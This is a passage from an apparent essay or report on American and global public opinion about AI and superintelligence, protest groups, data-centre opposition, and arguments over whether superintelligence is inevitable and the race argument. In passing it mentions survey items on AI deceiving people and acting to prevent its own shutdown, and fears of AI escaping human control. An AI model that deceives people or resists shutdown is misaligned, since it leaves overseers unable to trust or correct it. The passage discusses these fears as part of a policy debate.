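Public opinion of AI in general is also negative. The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted around the start of March, in which 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. In Quinnipiac University Poll's second survey titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses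 to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

But people can be uneasy about a technology and still want it. In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) released in July, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. About two thirds thought AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and nearly as many thought it would become too hard to say what is human and what is not. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, although more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. (The section on consent considers whether using AI amounts to agreeing to it.)

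The fear of extinction is also widespread. Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. In a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reported that poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which overstates the result, since only 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. People can also say they are somewhat concerned about something they think about only when a pollster raises it.

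Some people who fear an AI catastrophe are more worried about human misuse than about machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the larger group might not be reassured by a perfectly obedient superintelligence, since its owner could use it as a weapon.

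### The wish to slow it down

The most common survey question about AI policy is whether the technology is moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most of the rest thought the pace was about right.

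Other pollsters asked nearly the same thing in 2026 and got answers ranging from half to almost three quarters:

- Pew found 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.
- Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters held this view in a poll published in mid-September.

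The spread is far larger than the sampling error in polls of this size, so it must come partly from who the pollsters asked and how they asked. One difference is that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. The share who chose "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC survey, but fewer people told Pew that the pace was about right or too slow. This suggests that people who think AI is moving too fast are more settled in their opinion than people who don't, although the surveys were seven months apart.

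The figures do not show a surge during 2026, even though several of the surveys followed Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Quinnipiac's result on harm and good barely changed between March and September. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found more alarm about risks in mid-September. The warnings from insiders may have made people see the dangers as more serious without changing many minds about the pace of AI development.

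Democrats and Republicans may be starting to diverge on AI. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. Differences between the pollsters could explain part of the change. But in the meantime President Trump had opposed slowing down, citing competition with China, and voters often adjust their opinions to match their party's leader. If that is happening here, the broad agreement that opponents cite may not last.

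People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular remedy. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring support for a remedy when it asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. The question presents slower development as a drawback, but most respondents would have counted it as a benefit. A harder test would have been to ask whether they still wanted the standards if these delayed a cancer drug by five years. AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control is less informative, because hardly anyone favours losing control.

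### Why "slow, not stop" and the stop button both got majorities

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Two months later, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, found that 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing. It surveyed just over 2,000 people chosen to represent American adults. Either public opinion changed in the autumn or the two results measure different things.

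The second explanation is much more likely, because support for stopping depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Fox News gave voters only two options in December 2025, and neither was to stop.

| Survey | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for US AI companies, including stopping powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
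| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | Pause, because AI is now advanced enough, or keep building for the benefits | 48% pause |
| Blue Rose, November 2026, in Teslo | Press a button that stops AI from advancing, or leave it alone | 58% press |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

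People could tell Quinnipiac that they wanted AI to slow down, but the button question offered only no progress or full speed. Both results can therefore be right without anyone being inconsistent. For example, if the 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's survey would all press the button, about 60% of those who chose "slow down" would also have to press it to reach 58%. This is only an illustration, because the two surveys sampled different people.

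The questions also differ in what would stop and for how long. Quinnipiac's halt would end once someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while the Blue Rose button has no stated end. But the button only stops AI from advancing, so a person who likes today's chatbots could press it and keep them.

A button works at once, presumably in China as well as California, and nobody has to pay for inspectors or lose pension savings. An actual ban would have none of these advantages, and some of the 58% would probably drop away if the question listed the drawbacks. Fox did mention China, and its respondents still preferred caution by four to one. But "careful" is an easy word to agree with, and many developers would say they are already being careful.

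Together, the surveys suggest that about three quarters of Americans want at least a slowdown. Roughly 30% support a halt when they can choose a slowdown instead, and nearly 60% do when they can't. An opponent who cites the button result as a mandate for a permanent ban overstates it. But the companies have no mandate to continue as they are either, because the 47% who chose a slowdown wanted the opposite of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

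### Objection to superintelligence itself

Most surveys ask about "AI", which covers everything from a spam filter to an artilect. Only a few ask about superintelligence.

One of the clearest polls came from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building it. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the majority.

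The 58% may oppose different things. Bryson Gillette asked about *companies* building superintelligence, and some respondents might accept a public or international project. 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Anyone who objects for that reason might change their mind if scientists showed that control was possible, and the Statement on Superintelligence allows for that possibility.

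Teslo reports that in the Blue Rose survey, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, but only 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist at all. At least some people, then, would tolerate superintelligence if it were not in charge. The 45% figure is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring support for never building superintelligence, and it is not a majority.

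Blue Rose also found that 65% rejected a world without work, while 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. It is hard to know what people were imagining. For most adults, having no work means having no income, so respondents who pictured being evicted were not rejecting the companies' idea of success. An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, and then asked what they would want in that world. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, concludes that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. This suggests that some of the 65% were objecting to poverty, though it doesn't show that people would choose a world without paid work.

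Groups with a stake in the answer also sponsor surveys about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed Americans in 2025, shortly before it launched the Statement. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. That result depends heavily on the phrase "without proper safeguards". To its credit, the institute asked independent researchers to run more surveys of this kind.

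The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities considered the benefits of superhuman AI good reasons to develop it and the risks good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop it. However, the knowledge test partly measured alarm, because it covered whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and knowing that it can do these things gives people two reasons to fear it. This weakens the result as a reply to the complaint that the public is merely ignorant.

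These opinions may not be firm, since respondents hear a one-sentence definition of something that does not exist and answer a few seconds later. Public opinion on new technology has reversed before. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought test-tube babies were against God's will. By 1978, the year the first one was born, more than half said they would use the technique themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. Proponents might expect opinion on superintelligence to change in the same way, but one willing couple could try IVF while everyone else waited to see how it turned out. With superintelligence, people who would rather wait and see may have to live with the result too.

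### Whether the issue moves votes

A few days before the midterm elections of November 2026, Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence the results. The Bryson Gillette survey doesn't establish this, because it shows how many voters oppose superintelligence but not how many would stop supporting a candidate over the issue.

People can tell a pollster they oppose superintelligence without giving up anything else they want, but when they vote they have to weigh every issue at once, and they may care more about prices, health care or immigration. Even a voter who puts AI first can only vote on it if the candidates differ. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters in NBC's March poll had been just as sceptical of both parties. Trump's approval rating on AI was only 31%, but many of those who disapprove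 of his handling of AI presumably disapprove of him in general.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox poll, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Although worry about AI is widespread, a candidate who promises federal control of superintelligence cannot count on majority support for it.

AI has affected elections more visibly through electricity bills. In November 2025, two Democrats took seats from Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities, after a campaign about rising bills in which the power demands of data centres were an issue. Fortune reports that data centres also featured prominently in major races in 2026. These contests are evidence that people will vote over the industry's local effects, but they are very little evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

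### Opinion outside the United States

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If superintelligence would affect everyone, even a perfect survey of Americans would leave out nearly all the people affected, many of whom are less worried than Americans are.

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

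Ipsos, another polling company, did include China in its 2024 survey of 32 countries. It found that 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The difference is too large to dismiss, but Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Above all, they were judging products they could already buy, so the figures do not show that the Chinese public favours building superintelligence. Many Americans like ChatGPT but do not want a machine that outperforms all humans, and people in China could feel the same way about translation apps and face-recognition payments.

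Britain is one of the few other countries where pollsters have asked more directly about superintelligence. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. As with the Future of Life Institute's survey, the sponsor wanted that answer, but the figure is close to the 58% that Bryson Gillette found in the United States.

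### PauseAI and Stop AI

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the shared history of the two best-known protest groups whose main concern is superintelligence, and their disagreement about breaking the law.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what the group calls "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most capable new systems. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has local chapters in several countries and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. PauseAI US holds legal demonstrations, meets members of Congress and vets its volunteers. Elmore describes its approach as "democratic change through democratic means".

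Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to go further. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore says she threw them out because they favoured civil disobedience that broke the law. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which protests at the San Francisco offices of leading developers. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and later went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. Stop AI says that it removed both founders that year and that its present leaders, of whom there are five, are committed to nonviolence. (The section on violent backlash deals with the attacks and threats that have brought both groups under scrutiny.)

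Neither group looks like a mass movement. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in 2026, the Associated Press photographed what it called "a small group" with signs outside City Hall, and used the picture to illustrate its story about the 64% who think AI is moving too fast. The contrast is not very surprising, since most people who hold an opinion never join a group to promote it, and superintelligence has not yet caused anyone to lose a home or a job. A small turnout doesn't show how many people object, though it does suggest that few of them yet feel strongly enough to protest.

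The petition, the protests and the surveys are not fully independent evidence of public feeling, because they partly share a backer. The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement, paid for one of the main surveys on superhuman AI and, Goldman reports, is PauseAI's largest single funder. There is nothing improper about this, and the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results do not depend on the institute.

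### Data-centre groups

The fastest-growing organised opposition is local campaigning against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns in the United States, counted 396 groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. The counts are rough, because a group can be anything from a funded association with lawyers to a Facebook page with a dozen active members. Searching harder also turns up more groups, but growth this large is probably real.

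Most of these groups oppose a local data centre. A large data centre may use as much electricity as a city, and neighbours worry that they will have to pay for the new power lines. They also complain about water use, noise from cooling equipment, diesel generators, lost farmland, and tax breaks for a site that will employ few people once it is running. Many would object in much the same way to a warehouse or a quarry. Some of the data centres they oppose will store photographs and process bank payments, and will not be used to train advanced AI.

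In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a huge data centre, after residents protested about its demand for water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design cooled by air instead of water. The new design addressed one of the residents' main complaints, but it would not have reassured anyone who feared what the computers might be used to create.

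A local group can block a data center without delaying superintelligence at all if the developer builds the same computers somewhere else. Relocating them does not reduce the risk for opponents who fear human extinction.

Opposition to data centres still overlaps somewhat with opposition to superintelligence. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI, and residents who first worry about the water supply may come to question what a data centre is for. If enough towns refuse data centres, AI developers will also find it harder to get the computing power they need, whatever the residents' reasons. The data-centre groups could therefore do more than PauseAI to slow superintelligence, even though many of their members have never thought about it.

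## Whether superintelligence is inevitable

Public opposition matters only if it can change what happens, and many people in the AI industry think it can't. "Technology happens because it is possible," Sam Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes the remark in his newsletter, Obsolete, thinks "AGI is inevitable" is perhaps the most common answer to the question of whether anyone should build a technology that might kill everyone. He replies that technology comes from human choices, and that people have steered it before.

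The view that superintelligence is inevitable is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology follows a course that human choices cannot alter much. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weak version, society also influences technology, but technology has the stronger influence. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that scholars of science and technology have "conclusively rejected" determinism, by which they mean the idea that technology *alone* shapes society. A milder version is harder to dismiss, because armies and companies that pass up a powerful technology tend to lose to those that adopt it. Competition may therefore push very different societies in the same direction.

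### Eventually, soon, or whatever anyone does

"Superintelligence is inevitable" can mean any of three things:

- somebody will build it eventually
- somebody will build it soon
- nothing anyone does now can change when or how it happens

Opposition to superintelligence would be futile only if nothing could change when or how it is built. People often defend the claim that it will be built eventually, which is much easier to believe, and then talk as if they had shown that opposition is useless.

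Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects that "inevitable" sets no time limit, and almost anything will happen given enough time. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics, but that is no reason to cause it this year. He proposes adding a number of years to the word, so that "10-inevitable" means certain to happen within ten years.

Even if superintelligence is inevitable in the long run, a treaty that makes it less likely each year could make a large difference to people alive today. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds it, which gives about a 65% chance within ten years. If a treaty cut the yearly chance to 1%, the ten-year chance would fall to just under 10%, though the chance over five hundred years would still be above 99%.

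The argument that superintelligence will arrive soon rests on recent evidence, especially the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. But forecasts based on this evidence assume that the companies will keep developing AI, so they don't show that development can't be stopped.

### The argument from Mechanize

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the most forceful recent case for inevitability. It was written by the three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. The paper compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream, but it still reaches the bottom. The paper supports this comparison with three claims about history.

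Barnett and colleagues first claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, no matter who is around to make them. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones within hours of each other. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were normal in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

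They also claim that societies with no contact develop the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. If isolated societies keep finding the same solutions to their problems, there may be only one efficient solution to each.

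The remaining claim is that restraint fails when a technology gives a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. Americans could do without new nuclear power stations because they had coal and gas. Nothing substitutes for a nuclear weapon, so countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

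Barnett and colleagues then apply this to AI. They argue that a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would fall far behind. They also argue that people could not settle for AI that only assists workers, because someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that machines will eventually do virtually all human jobs.

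Machines that can replace people at work are not yet superintelligent. They could become so through recursive self-improvement, because they would also take over AI research, and competition would reward whoever used the better machines that resulted. This is plausible, but it requires the further assumption that nobody can stop at roughly human level. The Mechanize argument gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It holds that people can restrain a technology when they have a substitute that works about as well, and AI that could already do every job would be a substitute for superintelligence. It might be good enough for running hospitals and factories, but less adequate for a military whose enemy had something better.

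### Do inventions arrive on schedule?

Simultaneous invention shows that a technology seldom depends on a single inventor, but it doesn't show what happens when governments forbid the work. If Hall had become a banker, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult was free to carry on. Whittle and von Ohain were free to carry on too, and both their governments wanted faster aircraft.

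The examples are also all things that somebody invented. Knowing whether inventions usually follow soon after they become possible requires counting those that came late or never. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects some of these in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

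The estimate for GPT-4 has a different problem. Barnett and colleagues infer the available computing power from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which depends on how many chips people decided to buy. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that people also chose to bring the AI industry itself forward. Google could have kept the design behind today's language models secret but published it, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no financial return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess, but if he is even partly right, the timing was not fixed in advance.

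Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the technologies that different civilisations developed independently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to use on it. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows. He adds that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

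The llamas are a weaker example than the wheelbarrows, because Inca roads crossed steep mountains and often turned into stairs. A determinist can say that the wheel wasn't much use there and that it arrived with the Spanish anyway. Drago replies that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because determinists can count any adoption of a technology as convergence and explain any failure to adopt it by saying that it wasn't useful enough or that not enough time has passed. This objection is fair against the sweeping claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", but less fair against the narrower claim about large advantages, which historians could test if they agreed beforehand on what counts as large.

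Another way to protect the theory is to dismiss societies that don't fit it as too primitive to count, which Maas argues against in *No True Scotland*. If "civilisation" means a society with monuments, roads and an army, then all civilisations have them by definition. Cahokia, a large and complex society in North America, had no writing. Maas accepts that recent societies resemble ours more and may teach us more, but he sees no principled reason to ignore the others.

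Even where societies converged on the same invention, they could reach it at very different times. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mexico. Such convergence supports the claim that superintelligence will be built eventually, but a delay of two thousand years would more than satisfy most of its opponents.

### Technologies that people have held back

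Human cloning is the case opponents cite most. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and many other governments imposed restrictions. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviews *Wired* magazine's coverage of cloning between 1997 and 2002. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months, but none has been confirmed in the quarter century since.

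Dave Karpf thinks *Wired* misunderstood how science works when it imagined a rogue genius cloning a human. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, and a similar project with humans would have needed a team willing to deceive its university and risk their careers. Without public money or legal cover, work on human cloning never got that far.

Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge. A country that cloned its best physicist, for example, would have to wait for the clone to grow up. This is a good answer. The restraint on cloning held partly because countries gave up very little by not cloning, and superintelligence would be far more tempting. Still, Seed was as sure about cloning as today's determinists are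 about superintelligence, which is a reason not to treat confidence as evidence.

**Germline editing**, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, was a harder test of restraint. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and there was no rush to copy him. The norm survived this violation partly because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen embryos instead. With superintelligence, a single violation might be enough to cause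 the harm that restraint was meant to prevent.

The Asilomar moratorium lasted about seven months. In July 1974 eleven leading biologists, worried that bacteria carrying spliced DNA might spread disease, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, keeping a few off limits. The moratorium shows that competing scientists can stop when asked, at least for a short time and in a small field. The biotechnology industry then grew, as the moratorium's organisers intended.

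Utilities in the United States ordered no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2008, because costs rose, regulators tightened the rules, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. Borretti is wrong to call nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", since France gets most of its electricity from it and China is building reactors quickly. The American case shows that a rich country can forgo a valuable technology for decades, but, as Barnett and colleagues say, the United States had other sources of electricity.

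Drago replies that people can create substitutes. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before these could compete with coal. He would like AI developers to build powerful systems for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, instead of one system that does everything. Narrow systems might satisfy people who want new medicines, but they would do less for anyone who wants a general advantage over a rival.

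Barnett and colleagues consider **nuclear weapons** the true test, and the results are mixed. According to Verfassungsblog, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which implies that roughly three quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Sweden and Switzerland both looked into building a bomb and decided against it. A prediction in 1960 that every capable country would have nuclear weapons by now would have been badly wrong.

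The countries that gave up their nuclear weapons programs did so after others had succeeded, and several of them relied on American protection. Their restraint limited the spread of nuclear weapons but came too late to prevent their creation. If the main danger of superintelligence comes from the first one built, a similar record, with twenty-nine countries holding back and nine going ahead, would be a failure.

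Encryption is the determinists' best example. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, restricted its export, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to read people's messages. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad, but never charged him. By 2000 it had largely given up on controlling encryption. The controls were hard to maintain because software costs almost nothing to copy, and banks and online shops badly needed encryption.

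Some weapons were never built at all. Verfassungsblog mentions Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the radioactive "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Governments sometimes pass up a weapon only because it is useless, but Maas warns that it is easy to assume this in hindsight. Maas also warns that technologies nobody built leave little trace in the record, so people underestimate how often restraint has worked.

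### How hard AI would be to hold back

Superintelligence is more centralised than encryption, which helps those who oppose building it. Borretti asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. By his count, effectively two companies are at the frontier, both in San Francisco, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. So few researchers can do the work that they keep moving from one company to another. Drago also points to this scarcity, citing Meta, which reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer to a single researcher by 50%. Training the most advanced systems therefore currently takes equipment and people that a government could find.

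The concentration may not last. Suppose that a project costs $200 billion today and the cost of repeating it halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $200 million, which many companies and nearly every government could afford. A finished model is also a computer file, and once it leaks it is about as easy to copy as Zimmermann's program. The few firms at the frontier are therefore a reason to think that governments could delay superintelligence for some years, but a weak reason to think they could prevent it for good. (Whether China would join a halt, and how anyone would enforce it, belongs to the next section.)

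Maas writes that technologies were easier to restrain when they needed many years of work before earning any money, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. In 2022 he judged all three features absent or weaker for AI. The first two still are, because every step towards superintelligence produces something to sell and several companies are pursuing it at once. But he was writing before ChatGPT's release, and public dislike of AI is now much easier to find.

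### How people make the future sound settled

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) studies inevitability as a way of talking about AI. It compares people who expect AI to transform society with people who doubt it, and finds that they disagree less about the technology than about history, including whether progress speeds up forever or levels off. Both assumptions have led to wrong predictions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that human thought would be moving in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, who expects growth to level off, calculated that internet use would settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

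Mark Fisher and John Severini conclude that anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, rather than likely, has a great deal to prove. That still seems right, although some of the sceptical evidence they cite, such as research getting steadily less productive, predates the speed-up at Anthropic. They also argue that the belief itself affects what happens, since people who are sure that a powerful technology is coming have a reason to get there first. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a rumour that a bank is failing, which makes customers withdraw their money until the bank does fail. The comparison also implies that a race can be real even if it started from a false belief, and that one company won't escape it by privately changing its mind.

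*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) argues that two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, make AGI look like the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by particular firms and investors. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes a path to the Intelligence Age as if the destination were already there. He reduces years of disputed research and expensive bets to three words, "deep learning worked".

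Some of this is persuasive, but Barkett reads more inevitability into the essays than they contain. Altman says that the path is paved partly with "human will", which sounds like a choice. Amodei comes closest to invoking historical destiny in a passage about humanity's progress towards democracy, and he hedges it. Barkett acknowledges that two essays by chief executives can't show whether readers came to believe that AGI is inevitable.

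Karpf makes a simpler complaint, that talk of inevitability changes the question from *if* to *when*, so nobody has to explain why superintelligence is worth having. That is a good reason to ask Altman for an explanation, but it isn't evidence against the prediction, which could be true even if it is convenient for the people making it.

### From "it will happen" to "we may do it"

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, that doesn't give any particular company permission to build it now, as argued in the first section. A murderer can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually, because the victim had a right to live until then.

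Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay the change, but they say the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago takes this as a sign that they doubt their own claim, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen regardless. However, a person can consistently believe that an outcome is certain and want it sooner, but anyone who hastens it is responsible for the difference that makes.

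That difference could be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrived in 2033, and that each further year of safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point. A company that brought its arrival forward from 2035 to 2033 would raise the risk from 8% to 10%. With eight billion people alive, that is 160 million additional expected deaths. Delay would also do harm, including deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented, as discussed in the section on benefits. But a company can't ignore its own effect just because superintelligence was coming anyway.

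How superintelligence arrives also matters. Keller's criticism of Mechanize in *Water Above the Ocean* is useful because he largely shares Mechanize's determinism. He thinks the British Empire was bound to break up, but that how it broke up mattered a great deal. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Keller writes that "we should not pretend that we are innocent agents of gravity", though he expects a good outcome from AI on balance and doesn't want the United States to stop developing it unilaterally.

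A builder might reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if nobody can prevent superintelligence, nobody has a duty to prevent it. But each company can still decline to build it, just as a person who can't end burglary can still choose not to burgle. To justify building it, the builder must also argue that declining would do no good, or would do harm because someone worse would build it instead. This is the race argument, and it depends on facts about rivals that no general theory of technology provides.

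If superintelligence is inevitable in the long run, the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose would eventually fail, although it might delay superintelligence for decades first. Opponents would have reason to put less effort into preventing superintelligence forever and more into alignment research, laws and deciding who should be allowed to build it. Inevitability would weaken the case for the Statement on Superintelligence much less. The Statement asks builders to wait until scientists and the public agree, and they can do that even if superintelligence is certain to be built eventually.

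## If we do not build it, someone else will

Companies make the race argument about each other, and the American government makes it about China. If the argument is sound, a company that stopped because the public objected would not make the public safer, and might make it less safe.

### Two versions of the argument

According to the **futility version** of this argument, one developer's restraint changes nothing. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, other companies would hire its researchers and build the same machine a little later. In the **worse-rival version**, restraint does harm because whoever takes the lead will be less careful or use the machine for worse ends.

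The argument that stopping is futile because someone else would build superintelligence anyway is the weaker defence. It removes a reason to stop but gives no reason to build. It is also seldom quite true, since a leader who stops gives everyone at least the time the next developer needs to catch up. The argument that a less careful rival would build it instead does give a reason to build, but it requires builders to judge their own carefulness, and every company in a race can easily consider itself the responsible one.

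Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to the Statement on Superintelligence, combines the two versions of this argument. It predicts that a Western ban would push research into "less-regulated corners of the globe", give China a monopoly and leave the rest to rogue states and criminals. Criminals are an unlikely threat while advancing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The writer also believes that people have a cosmic duty to create "superintelligent mind children", and so would presumably oppose a ban even if there were no rivals.

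Dario Amodei argues that stopping would let a worse rival, an authoritarian government, build AI first. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

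Amodei makes a subtler claim, which he calls the "Race to the Top", about other companies. In his account, Anthropic adopts a careful practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing more recruits. He says this is different from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He concludes that the industry is safer with Anthropic in it, but concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. His main evidence is his own experience of hiring, which can show that companies copy each other but not whether the copying outweighs the acceleration.

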